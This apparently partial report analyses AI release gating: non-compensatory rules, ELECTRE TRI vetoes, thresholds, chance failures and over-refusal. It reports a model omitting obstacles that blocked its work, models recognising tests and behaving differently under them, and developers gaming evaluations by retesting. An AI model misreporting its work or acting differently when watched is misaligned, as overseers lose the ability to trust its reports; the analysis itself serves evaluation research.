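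| Share of dangerous requests caught | Misuse resistance of the system |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Half | 50 |
| Three-quarters | 60 |
| Nine-tenths | 66 |

With a gate at 50, the system passes if the filter catches at least half of the dangerous requests. The company has then improved the weak score itself rather than offset it with a strong score elsewhere. The calculation is optimistic, though, because attackers will look for requests that the filter misses. Users are also worse off whenever the filter sends a harmless question to the weaker model.

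The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions.

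The average of these mixed results could easily look like an improvement. A gate on honest reporting might have blocked the model, or might have let it through if the omissions were still rare enough. OpenAI's capability thresholds don't apply here, because they cover dangerous capabilities and leaving out bad news is a tendency. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI let one result make up for the other, since both may have met an internal standard. But it does show that a model can get worse on a safety measure and still be released, with a partial fix for one product.

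### What the White House Accord adds

Six companies have agreed on deadlines for some outside checks. Representatives of the six, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, met the Trump administration's AI task force in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Under the White House Accord, which the companies signed in September, they have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have also set a January date for board reviews.

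*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, notes that the accord is nonbinding. The standards could still matter a good deal if they include a minimum for each major risk. But "internal controls" could also mean only that a company must follow its own procedures. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of that kind about once a year. It checks whether the company followed its policy's main procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were safe. In such a review, an auditor could give full marks to a company that carefully documented why the benefits of a release outweighed a serious risk.

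### Release gates proposed by researchers

Researchers have only recently started to write stricter rules. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its survey with seven earlier ones and finds that none of those made release gating a main focus. Three proposals from 2026 show how a weak result could block a release, but all three are for companies that build products on top of AI models, where the decisions are smaller than whether to release a new frontier model.

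*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest example, a tool for checking systems that look up documents before answering a question. The tool gives each version one of four verdicts: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. Critical checks include those for leaked personal data and for missing documents that the answer needed. If a single test case fails a critical check, the tool blocks the whole version, even if someone set that check to "observe only" by mistake. People then review the result.

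The tool also never treats missing evidence as a pass. With averages, a developer can often raise a model's score by leaving out a weak result. Model P averages 71.25 on its four criteria, but it would average 85 if its developer left out the misuse test. Under the gate designed by Zeloni and colleagues, the missing test would lead to a review or no verdict.

Their experiments don't test the blocking rule, which can't stop a release over a problem that the tests miss. One experiment measures how well a language model can judge whether answers stick to the documents. A cheap judge ranked a good answer above a bad one only 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and a stronger judge managed 78 per cent. The other simulates a separate statistical check that compares a new version with the old one. When the new version was worse, the check still passed it in 22 to 35 per cent of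 cases under the recommended settings, compared with 29 to 42 per cent for a naive check.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, set two thresholds for every measure before anyone sees the results. The outer threshold is the minimum for any use, and the inner one is the target for wide use. The decision depends on the cautious end of each result's margin of error:

| Result | Decision |
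|---|---|
| Any measure misses its outer threshold | Reject |
| All meet the outer threshold, but at least one misses its inner threshold | Conditional use, with extra checks and a deadline to improve |
| All meet their inner thresholds | Wide use |

The method also ranks systems by a weighted average. It converts each result so that the outer threshold becomes 0 and the inner one becomes 1, then caps scores at 3 to keep one excellent result from offsetting a weak one. The cap doesn't fully prevent this, because the method also stops scores from falling below −1. With two equally weighted measures, a system that gets 3 on one and −1 on the other averages 1, the same as a system exactly on target for both. The gate prevents such offsetting, and Ali and colleagues say the average should never replace it.

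A pilot at a global bank applied both rules to credit memos drafted by Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 and checked by graders. Gemini had a lower rate of unsupported statements, at 1.6 per cent against 3.2, but the gate still gave it only conditional use because it caught 80 per cent of the required policy items and the inner threshold called for more than 80. Llama caught 95 per cent and met every inner threshold. In the ranking, Llama won by 2.59 to 2.45 with equal weights, and Gemini won by 2.62 to 2.37 when accuracy had more weight.

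Nobody recorded how many items the graders checked, so the bank couldn't calculate the margins of error that the rule requires. If they checked 200 policy items, the 95 per cent interval for Gemini's result would run from about 74 to 85 per cent. That range includes both the outer threshold (75) and the inner one (80), so the method would require more grading instead of producing a verdict. Ali and colleagues predict that companies will later reverse fewer approvals under a gate than under any weighted average, but they haven't yet tested this.

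*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes the ProofAgent Index. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software that calculates the index. The index scores an AI agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests, the instructions and tools it works with, its compliance with rules and the company's control over it, then takes the geometric mean of these scores. If the agent has a blocking fault, such as a critical safety failure, the index caps the result at 64, just below the 65 needed for a limited release.

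The cap keeps a blocked agent from passing, but it doesn't rank that agent last. An agent with excellent scores and a critical safety failure gets 64, while a mediocre agent with no such failure might get 60. Sorting by score puts the blocked agent first, so the "blocked" label has to appear next to the number.

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 set-ups, which combined three models, two industries, and either weak or thorough instructions and controls. Each set-up got its score from one group of tests and then took a different group, which it passed or failed. These are four of the results:

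| Set-up | Behaviour | Instructions and tools | Compliance | Control | Index | Blocked? | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, strong model, weak controls | 51 | 42 | 70 | 63 | 55.44 | Yes | Fail |
| Healthcare, weak model, thorough controls | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.00 | No | Fail |
| Finance, medium model, thorough controls | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.00 | No | Pass |
| Healthcare, strong model, thorough controls | 99 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92.17 | No | Pass |

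Across all 12 set-ups, the index ranked one that later passed above one that later failed in 31 of 32 possible pairs and tied them in the other. The behaviour score alone does better, because every set-up that failed scored below 53 and every one that passed scored at least 96. Bousetouane reports a much weaker result for behaviour alone, which doesn't match the published scores.

A healthcare model behaved badly in the first tests but scored 80 on the index, the same as a finance agent that behaved far better. High scores for its instructions, compliance and control offset its poor behaviour. The index rated the model ready for release with caveats, and it then failed the later tests. A minimum score for behaviour would have blocked the model.

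The cap never changed a result, because all six blocked set-ups already scored below 57 and the geometric mean alone would have kept them from release. The study of plasticizers had the same gap. Testing the cap would require an agent that scores well on all four measures but has one blocking fault.

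## How would a non-compensatory rule for AI evaluation reports work, and where would it fail?

A non-compensatory release rule would compare a model with fixed standards and reject it if it fell too far short on any critical criterion, however well it did on the rest. ELECTRE TRI, the sorting version of ELECTRE, can do this, but for most release decisions, simply requiring a minimum score on each critical criterion protects about as well and needs far fewer settings. Either rule will sometimes reject a sound model by chance, and neither can do much about a misleading test result.

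### Sorting one model against a fixed standard

A developer deciding on a release is usually assessing one model, so it needs to sort that model into a category, such as "release" or "don't release", rather than rank several. ELECTRE TRI, a method from 1992, does this by comparing the model with a reference profile, a list of scores that marks the border between two categories. Because it never compares models with each other, adding another model can't change the first one's result.

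*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) sets out the procedure. Suppose the profile is 60 on every criterion and the four criteria have equal weights. The analyst adds up the weights of the criteria on which the AI model scores at least 60. The model passes only if this total, called the concordance, reaches a majority threshold, here 0.7. Even then, it fails if it scores below the profile by at least the veto threshold, here 20 points, on any criterion.

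| | Capability | Misuse resistance | Honesty | Privacy | Concordance | Largest deficit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 0.75 | 30 | Reject |
| Model Q | 75 | 70 | 70 | 68 | 1 | None | Accept |

P would pass without the veto, but its 30-point deficit on misuse resistance blocks it, and no improvement elsewhere can change that. P's score of 95 for capability counts no more than a 60 would. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) makes the same point about sorting cars into categories, where excellence on one criterion does little to raise a car's category.

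This sharp veto is a simplification. The full method uses the same formula as ELECTRE III, in which a deficit starts to lower the credibility of the claim before it reaches the veto threshold. If discordance rises linearly from 0 at the profile to 1 at a 20-point deficit, a model with P's other scores needs about 45 on misuse resistance to pass, compared with just over 40 under the sharp veto.

The analyst also has to choose between two procedures for assigning categories. The pessimistic procedure starts with the highest profile and works down, placing the model just above the first profile it outranks. The optimistic procedure starts with the lowest profile and works up, placing the model just below the first profile that is clearly better than it.

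Because of the veto, P doesn't outrank the profile. The profile doesn't outrank P either, since it is at least as good as P on only one of the four criteria. The pessimistic procedure therefore rejects P, while the optimistic procedure accepts it despite the veto. A safety rule has to use the pessimistic procedure. *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (2025), which deals with airport terminals, also uses the pessimistic procedure, on the grounds that it suits customers while the optimistic one suits the service provider.

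Adding a second profile creates a third category. Suppose a profile of 60 allows a limited release and a profile of 70 allows a general one. Q reaches 70 on three criteria but scores 68 on privacy. Its concordance with the higher profile is 0.75, so it qualifies for general release. It would not qualify if general release required 70 on every criterion.

### Is a plain gate enough?

The ELECTRE TRI rule in the example uses one profile and a sharp veto, so a model passes if it scores at least 60 on three of the four criteria and above 40 on all of them. The table compares this rule with two plain gates. Its last three models are new.

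| Scores (capability, misuse resistance, honesty, privacy) | ELECTRE TRI | Gate of 60 on everything | Gate of 60 on misuse resistance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P: 95, 30, 80, 80 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Model Q: 75, 70, 70, 68 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 80, 75, 75, 55 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| 95, 45, 80, 80 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 80, 75, 35, 50 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

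Under ELECTRE TRI, a system can pass despite a narrow miss on privacy, which seems reasonable. But because the example treats all criteria alike, a system can also pass with a 45 on misuse resistance, which seems much less reasonable. A smaller veto threshold for misuse resistance would prevent this.

A heavier weight would also make misuse resistance compulsory. If it has a weight of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, the others total only 0.6 and can't reach the majority threshold without it. In general, a criterion becomes compulsory once its weight exceeds 1 minus the majority threshold. Requiring a minimum score of 60 on misuse resistance would have the same effect more directly.

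A company with several candidate versions of a model can apply a gate and then rank the versions that pass, as the plasticizer study recommended for chemicals. The student in Bouyssou and colleagues' car example did this without a formal method. He dropped six of the 14 cars for poor brakes and road-holding before comparing the rest, because a powerful engine is no use in a race if the chassis can't handle it.

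The gate is also much easier to set up, because it needs only one number for each criterion it covers. By Ersek Uyanık's count, the full ELECTRE TRI needs 21 numbers for four criteria and two categories: four weights, four profile scores, 12 thresholds and the majority threshold. With ten criteria and three categories, it needs 61.

The extra numbers are useful when a report has many criteria of moderate importance and evaluators want to tolerate a few small shortfalls but no large ones. Requiring a pass on every criterion would reject almost everything, while an average would hide the large shortfalls. When a report covers only a handful of grave risks, the extra numbers add little benefit and create more chances for error, because evaluators don't want good results on some risks to excuse a bad result on another.

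### Sound models that fail by chance

Suppose a model meets the standard on ten criteria, but each test has a 5 per cent chance of failing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the model has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one test (1 − 0.95^10).

The lowest score in a report misleads in a similar way, because it tends to fall as a developer tests the same model on more criteria. If a model's true score is 70 on all ten criteria, and test errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, its lowest measured score averages about 62. With 20 criteria it averages about 61.

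Evaluators can respond in several ways. The next table shows some of them for a rule that requires at least 60 on each of ten criteria, assuming independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. The sound model has a true score of 70 on every criterion. The unsafe model has the same true scores, except for a 52 on misuse resistance.

| Rule on each criterion | Sound model passes | Unsafe model passes |
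|---|---|---|
| Score at least 60 | 79% | 4% |
| Score at least 55 (a 5-point indifference threshold) | 99% | 27% |
| Retest any failure once and accept a pass | 99% | 11% |
| Fail only if clearly below 60 | Over 99% | 52% |
| Pass only if clearly above 60 | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| Test everything twice and average the scores | 98% | 1% |

"Clearly" here means that a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound lies on that side of 60. The indifference threshold, the retest and the lenient confidence bound all make both the sound model and the unsafe one more likely to pass. The strict confidence bound makes both less likely to pass. Ali and colleagues use the cautious end of the margin of error in their gate for business software, which would reject nearly every sound model if the tests were as noisy as these. Only better measurement, which costs money, would make the sound model more likely to pass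 and the unsafe one less likely.

Retesting is especially easy to abuse. BioPharm International describes how some drug manufacturers retested a batch until one sample met the specification, then accepted the batch on that result alone, a practice known as "testing into compliance". The unsafe model above has a 5 per cent chance of passing its misuse test on any one attempt, but a 43 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A release rule should therefore fix the number of retests in advance and count every result. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* specifically cautions about averaging results and borderline passes.

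Requiring a model to pass most of the tests, rather than all of them, also reduces false failures. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, works out when this is safe. In the main example, there are 100 flawed candidates for every good one, and a test passes a flawed model 30 per cent of the time and fails a good one 5 per cent of the time. The goal is for 99 per cent of the models that pass to be good.

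With ten independent tests, a candidate has to pass all ten, and the gate accepts 60 per cent of good models. With 20, it has to pass only 15, and the gate accepts nearly all good models. Adding tests can therefore make a gate both safer and more lenient, provided the tests' errors are independent.

A flaw that escapes one test often escapes similar ones. If a model must pass every test, reaching the 99 per cent goal takes 8 independent tests, but 74 if the underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3 and 5,182 if the correlation is 0.5. Fewer than one good model in ten would pass all 5,182. These figures are calculated from a simple statistical model, not measured from real release tests, but they suggest that many similar benchmarks provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

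Pollanen limits the majority rule to tests of the same requirement, so a developer can't use it to waive a mandatory requirement. If five tests measure whether a model helps with bioweapons, the majority can override one odd result, but good privacy results shouldn't override the bioweapons result.

When there is too little data, the verdict should be neither pass nor fail. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) handles this with exact confidence bounds and a third outcome, which would come up often in AI testing. A model that never fails in 20 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent at the same confidence level takes 299 trials without a failure.

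### Who chooses the thresholds?

Thresholds matter most under a non-compensatory rule. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates AI agents from 0 to 7 "stripes". An agent earns stripes through a weighted score on 40 capabilities, but a weak result on certain safety features holds it at one stripe whatever its score.

When the researchers rated 30 public agents from their code and documentation, gates set the level for 29 and the score for only one. Varying the weights and other scoring settings together changed at most one final level, but lowering the safety threshold by one point on a scale from 0 to 3 changed 13. The researchers chose that threshold by their own judgement and acknowledge that nobody has calibrated it against actual harm.

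Calibration may not be possible for frontier models because there are too few of them. In one of Pollanen's examples, proving from data that 99 per cent of passing models are good would take test results on about 221,000 flawed models, far more than the total number of frontier models.

That leaves asking people for their judgement. Ersek Uyanık advises against asking them for weights or thresholds directly, because they can't be expected to know how the method uses those numbers. Instead, an analyst should describe an example and ask which category it belongs in.

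Suppose a release panel would reject a model with P's other scores and 35 on misuse resistance, but would accept it with 50. Every rule that fits those two answers must also reject P, because P scores lower than the rejected model on misuse resistance and no higher on anything else. If the model had 42 on misuse resistance, some rules that fit the answers would accept it and others would reject it, so the analyst can ask the panel about that case. This is a much better use of the panel's time than debating whether the veto threshold should be 15 or 20.

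The panel could also specify which combinations of criteria are good enough, as in the non-compensatory sorting model, a simplified relative of ELECTRE TRI. According to *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020), theorists have analysed the model's axioms fairly completely, so they know what pattern of answers it can represent. But it suits only short reports, because the number of possible sets of acceptable combinations grows from 168 with four criteria to more than 2.4 trillion with seven.

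These techniques depend on somebody having the right to answer the questions. In Ali and colleagues' scheme for a bank, the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on the thresholds before they see any results. The pilot still contained a mistake, because the minimum standard allowed up to 50 per cent irrelevant content and the supposedly stricter standard allowed up to 55 per cent.

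The people who would suffer most from a disaster caused by a frontier model don't sit on the committee. A developer that sets its own thresholds can pick ones that its next model will meet. A regulator is biased towards strictness, since the public will blame it for a catastrophe but probably won't notice the benefits lost when it wrongly holds back a model. An outside body could reasonably set the minimums for severe harms, which would affect everyone, and let the developer set the rest.

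### Passing the test without being safe

If the threshold is 60, a developer has a strong reason to raise a model's score from 59 to 60 and no reason to raise it from 60 to 80, whereas an average rewards every point. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposed global standard, uses gates on several dimensions so that high accuracy can't make up for poor human control. It also warns that once a test becomes a compliance target, developers optimise systems to pass it instead of making them safe. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the general pattern of effort moving from what an evaluation doesn't measure to what it does. Gates don't prevent this shift, and they concentrate the reward at the threshold.

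A developer can also get an unsafe model to pass without training on the test, by testing repeatedly and reporting the best result. If the unsafe model with a true misuse score of 52 takes five similar tests, its best score reaches 60 about a quarter of the time. If the developer makes 20 equally unsafe versions of the model and tests each once, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three.

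Naik and colleagues mention cruder tricks, such as an approval step that approves everything by default, or a limit on an agent's running time that is too high to matter. Their scheme requires an agent to show its safety features in actual runs to earn more than two stripes, which should catch some of these tricks.

The usual defence against overfitting is to keep some tests private and replace them regularly, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. It would work best if someone other than the developer chose the tests. But a new test may be harder or easier than the old one, so a threshold of 60 would no longer mean the same thing. Evaluators would have to run both tests on the same models to adjust the threshold, and under a gate a small error in that adjustment can reverse the verdict.

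Leaving out a weak result can raise an average and can also prevent a veto. P would still have a concordance of 0.75 without its misuse score, so the rule must not allow acceptance when a result is missing on a criterion with a veto.

Missing evidence shouldn't count as a proven failure. In Naik and colleagues' study, 12 of the 30 agents had an undetermined level because the AI judges hadn't seen the files they needed. The researchers gave each of these agents a range of possible levels and reported the lower end as the headline result. For a release decision, the equivalent is to say "not yet" and list the tests still to run.

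Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because the result is present but may be wrong. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of evaluations from records of real use. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. The models did this when asked, so the results don't show that they look out for tests unprompted or behave better when they spot one.

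The evidence on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. A gate at 30 per cent would pass the model on the first figure and fail it on the second. But the model sometimes acted unsafely even after noting that it was probably in a test, and more obvious hazards may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution.

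*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' internal signals of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

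*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A release rule should treat such a case as a missing result. Adding a safety margin to the threshold instead would penalise models that behave the same in tests and in use, and nobody knows how large the margin should be.

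### Averages hidden inside a criterion

A veto doesn't protect against a deficit that is averaged away within a single criterion. Suppose misuse resistance is itself an average of four tests, and a model scores 90 on fraud, 90 on harassment, 90 on cyberattacks and 10 on biological weapons. Its misuse score is 70, well above the profile, so the veto never applies. The rule is non-compensatory between criteria, but the average within this criterion is fully compensatory, so the three high scores offset the failure on biological weapons.

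The student in Bouyssou and colleagues' example did the same thing when he graded three aspects of each car's brakes from 0 (a serious deficiency) to 4 (exceptional) and averaged the grades. A car with one serious deficiency and two exceptional grades would have scored 2.67, equal to the highest brake score among the 14 cars, and would have easily passed his safety check.

The veto should apply to the separate tests for the gravest harms, but more vetoes mean more false failures. If 20 vetoes each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a sound model, at least one will do so 64 per cent of the time. Evaluators should therefore average results from tests that repeatedly measure one thing, as two sets of questions about the same pathogens probably do, because averaging reduces noise. They should keep results separate when the tests concern different harms, such as bioweapons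 and harassment.

A similar problem develops as reports grow, because every new concern has supporters who want it to have a veto, and each request can be reasonable on its own. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their gate rejects more systems with every measure they add, and they limit it to measures linked to a material harm.

Evaluators could instead keep the total rate of false failures fixed. To hold it at 5 per cent across ten independent criteria, each criterion's rate could be only about 0.5 per cent. With a true score of 70 and the same errors as before, the minimum on each criterion would have to fall from about 62 to about 57. Each added veto would then lower the minimums for the others, which might discourage people from asking for more.

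Adding criteria also affects the vote in ELECTRE TRI. With equal weights and a majority threshold of 0.7, a model can pass while missing the profile on one of four criteria, or on three of ten. If a developer adds six easy criteria to four existing ones, a model can therefore fall short on misuse resistance, honesty and privacy and still pass, as long as no deficit is large enough for a veto. Anyone who adds criteria has to review the weights and the majority threshold.

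Even a separate test for each harm can hide how severe the failures were. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites research that criticises safety benchmarks for reducing complex scenarios to a simple pass or fail. A release gate then reduces those results to another pass or fail. The people deciding on a release should be able to read the worst responses, because a score of 59 could come from many trivial lapses or a few severe ones.

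### A model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on misuse resistance, so an evaluation report also needs a criterion for over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. Making a model more cautious usually improves its misuse resistance score and worsens its over-refusal score.

Suppose a developer can set an invented model to three levels of caution:

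| Setting | Misuse resistance | Legitimate requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85 | 35 |
| Medium | 58 | 58 |
| Lenient | 35 | 85 |

No setting passes if both criteria require a score of at least 60. An average would hide the conflict, because the strict and lenient settings both average 60 and only the medium setting averages less.

This result may be right. The model can't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones well enough, and the gate gives its developer a reason to fix that instead of reducing one kind of error by increasing the other. Some benchmarks test this ability directly. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, describes one called NESSiE, which uses paired cases and reports safety, helpfulness and success at both together. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on safety and zero on helpfulness, and one that answers everything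 would do the reverse. Both would score zero on the combined measure, so evaluators still need to see all three scores to tell them apart.

If the developer can't improve the model, the two criteria shouldn't have equal standing, because instructions for a weapon can't be taken back, whereas someone whose harmless question goes unanswered can usually ask elsewhere. A minimum of 30 for legitimate requests would let the strict setting pass but still block a model that refuses nearly everything. A model sold to security teams or hospitals might need a higher minimum, because a refusal there can do real damage.

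### Does a veto put an unlimited price on safety?

An economist would object that if no gain in capability can make up for a 20-point deficit, the rule makes avoiding that deficit worth more than any benefit, including a cure for a major disease. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits when they drive to work or take medicines with side effects.

The implied penalty for losing a point also changes abruptly. In the running example, a model that has already lost the vote on misuse resistance can fall from 59 to 41 with no further effect on its result, but falling from 41 to 40 outweighs all its other scores. It is hard to think of a kind of harm that works this way. A developer might also spend heavily on that last point when the same money would prevent far more harm elsewhere.

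Economists would instead estimate the cost of failures and weigh it against the benefits. Ali and colleagues include such a calculation. They multiply the rate of unsupported statements by the share that human reviewers miss, then by the cost of an error. If 1.6 per cent of 10,000 documents a year contain an error, reviewers catch 70 per cent of those errors, and each uncaught error costs 1,000 dollars, the expected loss is 48,000 dollars a year. A system with twice the error rate would be worth having if it saved over 48,000 dollars more a year. This approach is sensible for mistakes that a company can afford and correct, but Ali and colleagues still use their gate to decide whether a bank may rely on a system at all.

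The best reply to the economist is that some harms can't be undone. Gains made elsewhere can pay for repairs after an ordinary loss, but a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to make them. Suppose each release of a new model makes the world 10 per cent richer but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying everything. Expected wealth rises by 8.9 per cent each time, so every release passes a simple cost-benefit test, yet after 100 releases there is a 63 per cent chance that nothing is left.

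An economist can answer that this shows only that the penalty for catastrophic risk should be very high. An unlimited penalty would indeed forbid any release with any chance of catastrophe, however small, and holding a model back can also lead to deaths. But a veto still allows some risk. Setting the limit at 40 instead of 90 already accepts some danger in return for some benefit, so people make the trade-off when they choose the threshold.

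Making the trade-off in advance also has a practical advantage. Just before a release, estimates of the benefits come mostly from people who want to release the model, and the chance of a catastrophe is the hardest number to estimate reliably. A fixed limit prevents a generous guess about the benefits from deciding whether the model is released.

The objection is much stronger against vetoes on limited, reversible harms. If a model adds slightly too many disclaimers or falls a few points short on a general privacy test, people can measure, compensate for and correct the damage. It makes no sense to let such damage outweigh every possible benefit, so a weighted vote or even an average would work better. Someone who thinks a veto on a graver harm is too strict can still argue for a lower threshold, preferably before the next model's results come in.
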